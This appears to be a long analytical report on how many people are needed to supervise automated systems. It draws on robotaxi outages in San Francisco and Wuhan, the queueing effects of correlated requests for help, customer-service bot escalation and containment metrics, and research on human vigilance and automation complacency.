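Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, counting each stop separately even if the same car stopped several times. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the other 60 or so, somebody had to retrieve the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) confused stops with cars when it reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice the 829 that were in the area.

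Waymo argued that the total overstates its cars' effect on traffic. Some stops were caused by traffic jams or other drivers' erratic behaviour rather than dark signals, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The objection is reasonable, but Waymo keeps the length and location of each stop confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,593 stops blocked a road, or for how long.

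The number of dark signals doesn't fully explain the delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the day, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them. Even if every crossing had needed a 20-second answer, 70 assistants with no other work could have given all the answers in about 33 minutes. Waymo had that many on duty two months later. The delays may have occurred because requests came in bursts, took longer than usual to answer, or went to a small group of certified staff.

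In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, helping the four at the back won't get them moving until someone frees the one in front. An assistant who takes requests in order of arrival could therefore be busy without getting any cars moving.

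### Delays to emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city reports that a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews at the burning substation. The first crew had arrived there at 2:20 p.m., long before the surge in requests, so overloaded assistants probably weren't to blame in that case.

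The people who answered Waymo's hotline for emergency services also faced a surge. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. The dispatchers were already busy, because they received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. A supervision ratio that counts only remote assistants would not reflect this bottleneck or any shortage of crews to retrieve cars.

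The city acknowledges that it can't always separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout, and that most of its emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. It also believes it missed many incidents because its staff were too busy to record them. The times it gives for the ambulance and the hotline calls are stronger evidence than the total of 42, which depends on who happened to report a problem.

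Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The old confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment, when it had fewer cars. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and said that it had improved hotline training and created a system for prioritising problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

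### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) puts the start at 8:57 p.m. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars.

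Passengers could open the doors, but some were stranded on fast ring roads. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one man spent nearly two hours in a car with lorries speeding past on both sides, and his calls from the car's screen kept cutting off. Another passenger got through within seconds and was told there was a "network fault", according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

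That passenger's account fits the most likely explanation, which is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform and a safety rule then made them stop where they were. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, states that this is what happened. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) two days after the stoppage also suspected a communication failure. However, the police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure", and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not disclosed the specific cause.

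If the cars did lose their connection, extra remote assistants could not have helped, because they would have had no way to advise the cars. More telephone staff could have helped passengers, and more field crews could have cleared the roads sooner. In San Francisco the assistants could still reach the cars, so having more of them would probably have shortened the waits.

China responded by restricting the whole industry. The government stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, and three agencies called for local reviews, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* said that companies could not add cars, start pilots or enter new cities, though Reuters could not verify this.

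The freeze can't have stopped all growth. *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Pony.ai added about 250 cars in the two months to 24 May, perhaps under permits it already held. China was issuing authorisations again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go itself returned to three Wuhan districts in August, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026).

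A new technical standard may matter more than the freeze. The July commentary describes a draft, completed in June, that requires a car to cope using its own systems if its connection is unstable or remote help fails. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that China's new safety standards take effect on 1 July 2027.

### Why average exception rates fail

Suppose ten people share a queue of requests from 200 machines. Each machine sends one request an hour, and each request takes a minute to handle. They can handle 600 requests an hour but receive only 200, so each person is busy about a third of the time. If the machines need help independently of one another, about one request in 400 has to wait.

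Suppose a power cut causes all 200 machines to send that hour's request within the same five minutes. Requests arrive at 40 a minute, but the staff can handle only ten. After five minutes they have dealt with 50, and the other 150 take another 15 minutes. The last machine to send a request waits about 14 minutes for help to start, and the average wait is about seven. If all 200 had stopped at the same instant, the last would have been out of action for 20 minutes.

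Over the whole hour, the exception rate is still one per machine, the handling time is still a minute and the staff are still busy a third of the time. A manager who saw only these averages couldn't tell the two hours apart, but the largest number of requests in any five minutes would show the problem.

Doubling the fleet and the staff would leave these waits unchanged, because a shared cause can occupy all the staff at once. Pooling staff across cities still helps if only one city loses power. If five cities like this one shared 50 people, the four with power would keep about 13 of them busy, and the remaining 37 could keep the longest wait under a minute. The same pool would be overwhelmed if a software fault stopped the cars in all five cities, and AI agents that run on the same model could similarly fail together.

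Even without an accident, the way a hospital assigns work can also make requests for help coincide with busy periods. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) compares rules for choosing which transport jobs to give robots instead of human porters. The rules that reduced late deliveries tended to send robots when all the porters were busy, so it was more likely that nobody was free when a robot needed help. Under one such rule, robots waited an average of 6.3 minutes for a person, compared with 4.9 minutes when the hospital chose their jobs at random.

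### Staffing for requests that arrive in batches

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) calculates how many remote staff a centre needs when requests arrive in batches. In its model, each batch immediately adds to the number of open requests. Staff then clear them at full speed while everyone is busy, and more slowly once some people have nothing to do. The paper looks for the number of staff at which open requests would exceed the people available only 0.1% of the time.

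For a centre that receives many batches, they give an approximation:

$$\text{staff needed} \approx n\rho + z\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)\rho}{2}}$$

Here n is the number of requests in each batch, and ρ is the average number of batches that arrive in the time it takes to handle one request. The first term is the average number of busy people and the second is the reserve. The value of z depends on how rare overloads should be, and is about 3.1 if they should occur one-thousandth of the time.

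Suppose 100 requests arrive per minute and each takes a minute. If they arrive one at a time, the centre needs about 131 people. If they arrive in batches of ten, it needs about 173, although the total work is the same. Doubling the size of each batch raises that number to about 342, while doubling the number of batches raises it to only about 303. Daw and colleagues conclude that managers who treat batches as a higher average rate of requests will always hire too few people.

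In their scenario, most batches come from simulation, unlike the batch in San Francisco. When one car needs help, software would simulate hundreds of situations it might meet next and send them all to remote staff. The same mathematics can describe a power cut that affects hundreds of cars, but the staffing target doesn't suit such a rare event. One-thousandth of a year is nearly nine hours, so a centre could be overwhelmed in every power cut and still meet the target.

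Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows that demand for help in an emergency can far exceed the average. Goodall assumed that automated cars did all the driving in the United States, that they needed help once every 397 hours, and that each request took an operator five minutes. About 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could then support the whole country. But if the authorities locked down Boston, as they did during a manhunt in 2013, about 147,000 cars there might need help at once. Even if all 19,000 operators were on duty and helped only Boston, the last cars would wait more than half an hour. The wait would be far longer if operators had to drive each passenger home.

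### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the example of 200 machines that all send a request within five minutes.

| Change | Requests | Longest wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten people on duty) | 200 | 14 minutes |
| Twenty people on duty | 200 | 4.5 minutes |
| Half the machines cope without help | 100 | 4.5 minutes |
| No new requests after the first two minutes | 80 | 5 minutes |
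| Half the fleet, same staff | 100 | 4.5 minutes |
| Half the fleet, half the staff | 100 | 14 minutes |

**Reserve staff** are expensive because they seldom have anything to do. In the example, ensuring that no machine waited would take 40 people, who would normally be busy only 8% of the time. A reserve is more practical if the worst case is small and predictable. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (Ramesh and Thomas, 2026) simulated drones that needed replacing when their batteries ran low, which tended to happen at the same time because the drones had similar routes. A standard formula that assumes independent requests provided enough spares for only 69.9% of missions in the hardest case. Adding four drones raised this to at least 99%. A robotaxi company would need a much larger reserve, since a blackout can affect hundreds of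 cars.

**Reducing requests** can shorten waits as much as adding staff. In the example, if three-quarters of the machines could continue without help, ten people could answer the remaining requests as they arrived. Waymo's blackout marking works this way, and it costs little once the software exists. But it removes a human check. If a car misjudges a dark junction and crosses without requesting help, nobody may notice the mistake. Marking a region by mistake could also affect every car in it.

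**A safe state that a machine can reach without a person** makes long waits less harmful. A driverless car that can leave the traffic lane by itself can wait two hours for help without delaying an ambulance. Engineers call the state a car should reach when it can't continue safely a *minimal risk condition*, and it often means stopping with the hazard lights on. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews incidents in which stopping caused new problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's narrow North Beach streets and couldn't clear the road. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as intended but still partly blocked traffic.

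This is the only remedy here that would still have worked in Wuhan after the cars lost their connection. But it is hard to achieve, because a car in gridlock may be unable to reach a free kerb. A safe state also doesn't last indefinitely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic drained their batteries, which a remote assistant can't recharge, and blocked roads for hours.

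**Early suspension** prevents further requests for help, but cars already on the road still have to return. In the San Francisco blackout, the city received most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo acted sooner when a storm approached in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, it reduced its fleet beforehand and paused service at about 11 a.m., but floodwater stranded at least two cars. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to stop before the next storm arrived, five days later. Waymo can do this for storms because they are forecast, but a substation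 fire comes without warning. Suspension also takes away transport when some people may badly need it.

Limits on fleet size reduce the number of cars that can block roads, but they shorten waits only if the company keeps more staff per car, as the last two rows of the table show. San Francisco has asked regulators for a more flexible measure than a cap, emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. Regulators could also require a company to show in a drill how quickly it can clear its existing cars before it adds more. The drill would need to include a lost connection, since a company could pass a drill without one by bringing in extra assistants for the day.

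## What do call-centre bots show about handing work back to people?

A robotaxi that needs confirmation at a dark junction stops and waits for it, but a customer-service bot that can't solve a problem may keep talking until the customer gives up. The problem then never reaches staff, so a company that judges its bot by how rarely staff step in can count this failure as a success. Even a bot that works well tends to take the easy problems and leave staff the slow ones, so their workload falls proportionally less than the number of customers they deal with.

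### How a bot decides to escalate

A bot escalates when it passes a customer to a person. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns companies' written policies into automated checks, counts an escalation when the bot transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a specialist or promises that a person will be in touch. Giving out a phone number doesn't count, because the customer then has to start again. The check treats both missed and needless hand-offs as errors.

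The simplest bots work through a list of possible fixes and hand the customer to a person if none works. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models this as a series of attempts, each with its own length and chance of success. Suppose each attempt takes a minute and, of 100 customers, the first attempt helps 50, the second ten more and the third two more. A company that counts only hand-offs will always favour the third attempt because it saves staff two conversations, even though it makes the other 38 customers wait an extra minute for a person.

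Bots built on language models can also hand a chat to a person when it shows signs of trouble. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a bot that Alibaba tested on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. One program monitored the customer's messages for frustration, and another for requests the bot couldn't handle. Either could pass the chat to the worker responsible for it, who could also take over unprompted. Of 11,069 chats, 44% went to the worker because the bot couldn't handle the request and 9% because the customer seemed frustrated. Workers took over unprompted in 12%, and the bot finished the remaining 35% alone.

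The customer's manner can change the escalation rate too. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested bots on simulated customers. When a bot could escalate, it did so in 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer but 31.2% with one type who kept talking after the bot gave its decision. Most of those extra hand-offs were mistakes. A company that tests its bot only on neutral customers could therefore badly underestimate how many staff it needs.

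Counting a bot's offers of human help can also be misleading. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested two versions of an assistant on real users. In the new version, the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that transferred a user who had asked for a person fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the overall rate of hand-offs to people hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the new version didn't save staff much work.

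### Why containment is not resolution

The *containment rate* is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. It is easy to measure, but it counts customers who give up as well as those who get the right answer.

The phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) shows how much a containment rate depends on the definition of containment. According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, the line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million, employees handled 33 million, callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million got a busy signal. Automation handled 37% of all calls, or 51% of the calls that received service. If containment includes every call that ended without reaching an employee, the rate was 65%, although many of those callers hung up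 while waiting for one.

The 35 million calls that automation handled weren't all successes either. The agency counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up without giving a response or completing a task. So someone who answered one question, heard an irrelevant reply and hung up could presumably count as handled. KFF Health News reported that callers had received "canned, unrelated responses" from the agency's bot. In a post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue, but callers who dealt only with automation don't get that survey.

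Callers who reach the queue for a person may still not get help. About 24 million callers received a callback, after an average wait of 109 minutes. The agency cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

The US tax agency, the IRS, has similar problems with its chat service for people who owe tax. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that staff used one code, "resolved or deflected", both when a chat satisfied the taxpayer and when they sent the taxpayer to another department. Even with both outcomes counted, only 46% of live chats received that code in 2023 and 2024. In the rest, the taxpayer left before reaching anyone, the chat disconnected or staff told the taxpayer to phone. The percentage is rough because the records contained more codes than chats.

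Taxpayers reach those staff through a scripted chatbot, which failed to recognise or properly answer 44 of the 53 search terms the auditors tried. The chatbot asked users whether its answers had helped, but the IRS didn't collect their replies. MeriTalk reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful, a figure that presumably comes from other surveys.

Repeat contacts are a better test of whether a problem is solved. At Alibaba, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and people had handled nearly all of those chats. The rate for chats that the bot finished alone was about the same as for similar chats that people handled. The bot's containment rate was 35%, so it finished 35 of every 100 chats assigned to it without a worker. If about 43% of those 35 also led to a repeat contact, only about 20 of the 100 ended without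 a worker and without the customer returning within a week.

### What happened after a hand-off

Alibaba's experiment randomly gave the bot to 302 of 647 workers. In the standard chats that the bot could take, average ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The rate of repeat contacts did not change significantly in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points in a second analysis that used hourly data. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, probably because the workers could give those customers more attention.

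Wang and colleagues then matched each chat that began with the bot to a similar one that a person handled throughout.

| How the bot's chat continued | Share of chats | Length compared with a person's chat | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Bot escalated a request it couldn't handle | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
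| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Bot escalated after signs of frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

The lengths come from the paper's logarithmic results. Its text reads those results directly as percentages, which exaggerates the largest saving as 65%.

Workers could usually rescue a chat when they took over only because the request was too hard for the bot. They did much worse when the customer was already frustrated. In those cases the hand-off came later in the chat, and workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should take over earlier.

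That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the harm of a late hand-off. Although the matched chats started out alike, every chat in the bottom row had gone badly by the time a person took over, while many of their matches must have gone smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers might have become just as annoyed with a person. Alibaba could test this by randomly varying how sensitive the frustration alarm is.

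The experiment is also more than two years old, and bots have improved since, but phone calls remain difficult for them. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice bots on simulated calls that they should have been able to complete without a person. The best system completed 45% of the calls and the worst 17%. The success rate fell from 56% on calls with two requests to 24% on calls with four, although the tasks also differed in other ways. When a system with typical results repeated the tasks, there were 45 that it passed on some attempts and failed on others, so one successful test is weak evidence that a bot can do a job reliably.

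### The selection effect

Suppose a call centre gets 1,000 contacts a day. Staff spend 4 minutes on each of the 600 easy ones and 12 minutes on each of the 400 hard ones. The company then introduces a bot that resolves 540 of the easy contacts.

| | Before the bot | After the bot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts for staff | 600 | 60 | −90% |
| Hard contacts for staff | 400 | 400 | None |
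| Total contacts for staff | 1,000 | 460 | −54% |
| Staff time | 7,200 minutes | 5,040 minutes | −30% |
| Average handling time | 7.2 minutes | 11 minutes | +52% |

The number of contacts falls by 54%, but the work falls by only 30%. If staff were busy 70% of the time before and the company cut 54% of them, the rest would have to be busy 107% of the time. To keep them at 70%, it could cut only 30% of the jobs.

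The saving shrinks further if staff have to read what the bot has already tried. An extra minute on each of the 460 remaining contacts would reduce the saving from 30% to 24%, and an extra 4.7 minutes would eliminate it.

Alibaba's bot shows this kind of selection. Payment questions made up 73% of the chats it finished alone but 41% of those it escalated because it couldn't handle the request. Problems after a purchase made up 3% of the chats it finished alone and 20% of those escalations. Alibaba had already judged all of these chats standard enough for the bot, and such chats made up less than a tenth of the total.

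### How many conversations one person handles

A phone worker takes one call at a time, but a chat worker can help one customer while another types. Alibaba's workers had an average of 3.14 chats open when a new one began, including any they were supervising for the bot. The IRS limited its staff to three chats at once and lowered this to one in April 2025. TIGTA, which audits the IRS, warned that handling several chats could worsen service and lead staff to give one taxpayer's information to another. IRS records wrongly show one person handling 603 chats at once, possibly because staff had left finished chats open.

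Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and the SSA don't appear to have published how many people oversee their customer-service bots. Alibaba comes closest, but its experiment didn't test one person supervising many bots. The 302 workers shared about 11,500 bot chats over 17 days, or a little over two each per day, and spent most of their time on other chats.

The two US audits don't give the number of staff per team leader either, but we can estimate from them what share of the work managers check. The SSA requires managers to observe at least three calls per phone employee each month, according to SSA OIG's *Controls over the Social Security Administration's National 800-number Service* (2023). Each employee answered about 600 calls a month in the year to September 2025, so three observations would cover about 0.5% of them. IRS managers reviewed one live chat per worker per month. If the recorded chats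 were divided among 159 workers, that would be about 0.6% of each worker's chats, though the IRS may have had more workers at the time.

Such small samples can easily miss a worker's mistakes. If an employee makes a serious error in 1% of calls, three randomly chosen calls have only a 3% chance of including one. Sampling works better for a bot because all its conversations come from the same system. At the same error rate, 300 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 95% chance of including an error, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Spread across 100 employees, 300 checks would cover only three calls each.

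### Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Air Canada

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but it reversed the decision the next month. The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank admitted in a statement to HRD that it "should have been more thorough" in assessing how many staff it needed (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

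Even if the bank's figure was right, 2,000 fewer calls a week seems too small a change to replace 45 people. If calls took 4 to 12 minutes, and staff worked 38 hours a week and were busy 70% of the time, the reduction would save the work of 5 to 15 people. Calls would have to average 36 minutes to justify all 45 cuts, unless the bank expected other savings.

The case shows that a poor staffing forecast can also weaken supervision, since a team leader who is answering phones can't check anyone else's work. It isn't evidence that the bot gave customers bad answers. The union had an interest in emphasising the disruption, and the bank's apology didn't settle whether calls had risen.

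Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made one of the best-known claims for a customer-service bot. It said the bot handled two-thirds of its chats and did the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). It also said that conversations lasted two minutes, compared with 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

The selection effect may explain part of the difference in length. In the earlier example, the bot's contacts would average 4 minutes and the staff's 11, even if the bot worked no faster than a person. The same effect could distort the claim about 700 staff. The bot in that example handles 54% of contacts but does only 30% of the work, so a company that counted contacts would greatly overstate how many people the bot had replaced.

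Klarna later scaled back its plans to replace human staff, but it kept the bot. By the third quarter of 2025, it said the bot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to recruit people who could log in when demand rose, while the bot handled the easy questions.

In February 2026, Klarna's chief executive said that a growing share of staff would support customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). A larger share needn't mean more people. Klarna says its total headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, so the share in customer support would have to roughly double to keep the number of support staff the same. Klarna's partial return to human staff suggests that it still needed people for some of the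 work, but doesn't show how many it needed, or whether they check the bot's answers as well as taking over from it.

The **Air Canada** case is older and concerns a silent error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later said the airline didn't allow this. DWW notes that the chatbot had linked to a page that contradicted its advice.

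According to Law360, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal still held the airline responsible. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

That chat would have looked like a success by the usual measures, because the customer got a clear answer and bought a ticket. More staff to handle escalations wouldn't have helped, since nothing prompted the chatbot to escalate. A reviewer could have found the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy pages. But we can't tell from one small-claims case how often the chatbot made such mistakes, so we don't know how many answers they would have had to check to find one.

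## How does human attention limit supervision?

Having someone check the Air Canada chatbot's answers would have helped only if the reviewer was still attentive when the wrong answer appeared. People's attention fades when they monitor something for a long time, and they miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. They also check a machine less once they rely on it, and lose time whenever they switch between machines. A supervisor who has enough time for twenty machines can therefore still oversee them badly.

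### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched for German submarines by radar on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple version of the task in a laboratory. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank clock face every second. They had to report each time it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times every half-hour.

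The volunteers caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, and slightly fewer after that. Many later experiments found the same pattern. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review by the US National Research Council, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Mackworth could reduce or even eliminate the decline in vigilance by interrupting people with a phone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reports that urging them to concentrate had no effect. Noyes adds that shorter sessions helped, and that amphetamines did for a while. Employers can therefore try shorter sessions, breaks and feedback, but reminding staff to stay alert probably won't help much.

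Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at telling a target from the background, more reluctant to report something they aren't sure about, or more likely to look away or daydream for a few seconds. The cause matters because a clearer display might fix the first problem but would do little for someone who is daydreaming and needs a break.

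These causes are hard to tell apart. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that researchers often mistake growing caution for failing perception. People who become more cautious should report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. But if a task is so easy that they hardly ever raised false alarms to begin with, only the drop in reported targets shows up in the results, so they seem to have become worse at seeing the targets. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used signals of varying strength to get round this problem and found evidence for all three causes. Other researchers later applied the same method to a larger data set and found evidence for lapses of attention but not for failing perception.

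Researchers also disagree about how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that experimenters create the decline by forcing people to stare at a dull display, and that people are adapting sensibly to a bad situation. On this view, whoever designed the job is at fault. *The vigilance decrement* agrees that many experiments are somewhat artificial. Researchers are still working out how to improve them, and *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance for studies in other settings.

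Laboratory tests may well exaggerate how quickly people get worse, since most workers can stand up, chat or do something else for a minute. But the tests may also make the job easier, because targets typically make up 2% to 5% of what people see in the laboratory and, as Grier et al. (2003) note, may be even rarer at work. An experiment could therefore overstate the decline during a shift and still understate how much people miss overall.

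Adding displays has had inconsistent effects on how performance declines over time. Jerison asked people to watch three displays and found that they got worse from the first signal, instead of after five or ten minutes. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the volunteers missed signals throughout. An employer who checked only whether operators got worse during a shift might conclude that they could handle 36 sources, even if they had been missing problems from the start.

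### Rare problems are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that people who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. They also raise fewer false alarms, but these habits suit a supervisor badly if a missed problem does far more harm than a needless check.

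Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, questioned whether people fail to see rare targets. Their volunteers had got used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes pressed that key too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer greatly reduced the misses. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections with more realistic images of luggage, people still missed many rare targets. A button that undoes the last approval is therefore worth having, but it can help only if the reviewer realises that something was wrong.

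The effect also appears outside small experiments. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less at stake than airport staff, so the percentages may differ at real checkpoints.

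Better evidence comes from professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses.

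This effect partly offsets the benefit of better machines, because they make errors rarer. Suppose Dana, the clerk who approves supplier payments, misses errors at the same rates as the volunteers searching luggage. If 10% of her agents' payments contain errors, she misses 160 of the 1,000 errors in every 10,000 payments. If the agents improve and only 1% contain errors, she misses 30 of the 100 errors. The agents make 90% fewer errors, but the number she misses falls by only 81%.

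That is still a large improvement, but the office could lose it by raising the supervision ratio. If Dana had to approve more than about five times as many payments, she would miss more errors per day than before the agents improved. This assumes she could spend as long on each payment as she does now, which she couldn't. Nobody has shown that people checking invoices miss errors at the same rate as people screening luggage, so the calculation only illustrates the effect.

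Mixing known errors into the work reviewers check, and telling them immediately whether they caught each one, might help. In laboratory searches this reduces misses, but mainly for the kinds of target people have practised on. Fake duplicate payments might make someone who checks payments better at spotting duplicates but not at spotting a wrong bank account.

### Reliable machines get less checking

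People also look less often at a machine they have come to rely on. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 24 people in a flight simulation had to steer with a joystick, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that was meant to handle engine faults. When the system missed a fault, they had to notice and correct it themselves.

For some people, the system handled a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant system noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose system switched. Some of the constant systems handled barely half the faults, so people seem to have relied on consistent automation even when it was poor.

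When people only had to watch the engine system, they noticed its failures very well, however steady it was. So the problem arose when other tasks competed for their attention. This is normal for anyone who supervises several machines, because watching one takes attention away from the others.

Moray (2003), in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*, objected to calling this complacency. People who divide their attention sensibly should look less often at things that seldom go wrong, so they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. To prove that they checked too little, researchers would have to compare how often they looked with how often they should have looked, because a missed failure alone doesn't show it.

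The objection is right about blame, and it affects the choice of remedy. If supervisors already divide their attention well, telling them to be more suspicious of one machine will make them neglect another, so they need fewer machines or a better alarm. But an employer deciding how many machines to assign each supervisor has to plan for missed failures whether the supervisor was careless or sensible.

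Lack of practice has a slower effect. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the job and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least ready when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is beginning to happen to people who oversee AI agents. Supervisors may therefore handle a machine's failures less well after a year than their first month with it would suggest.

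### Switching between machines has a cost

Supervisors of many machines also have to keep changing what they are thinking about. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people a letter next to a digit and had them classify the letter twice, then the digit twice, and so on. The first answer after each switch took roughly a fifth of a second longer, even though people knew the switch was coming. More time to prepare shortened the delay but didn't remove it.

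Losing one's place can matter much more than a delay of a fifth of a second, which hardly matters when an exception takes two minutes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 people carried out a series of steps in a fixed order, with occasional interruptions. They were twice as likely as usual to do the wrong step next after an interruption averaging 2.8 seconds, and three times as likely after one averaging 4.4 seconds.

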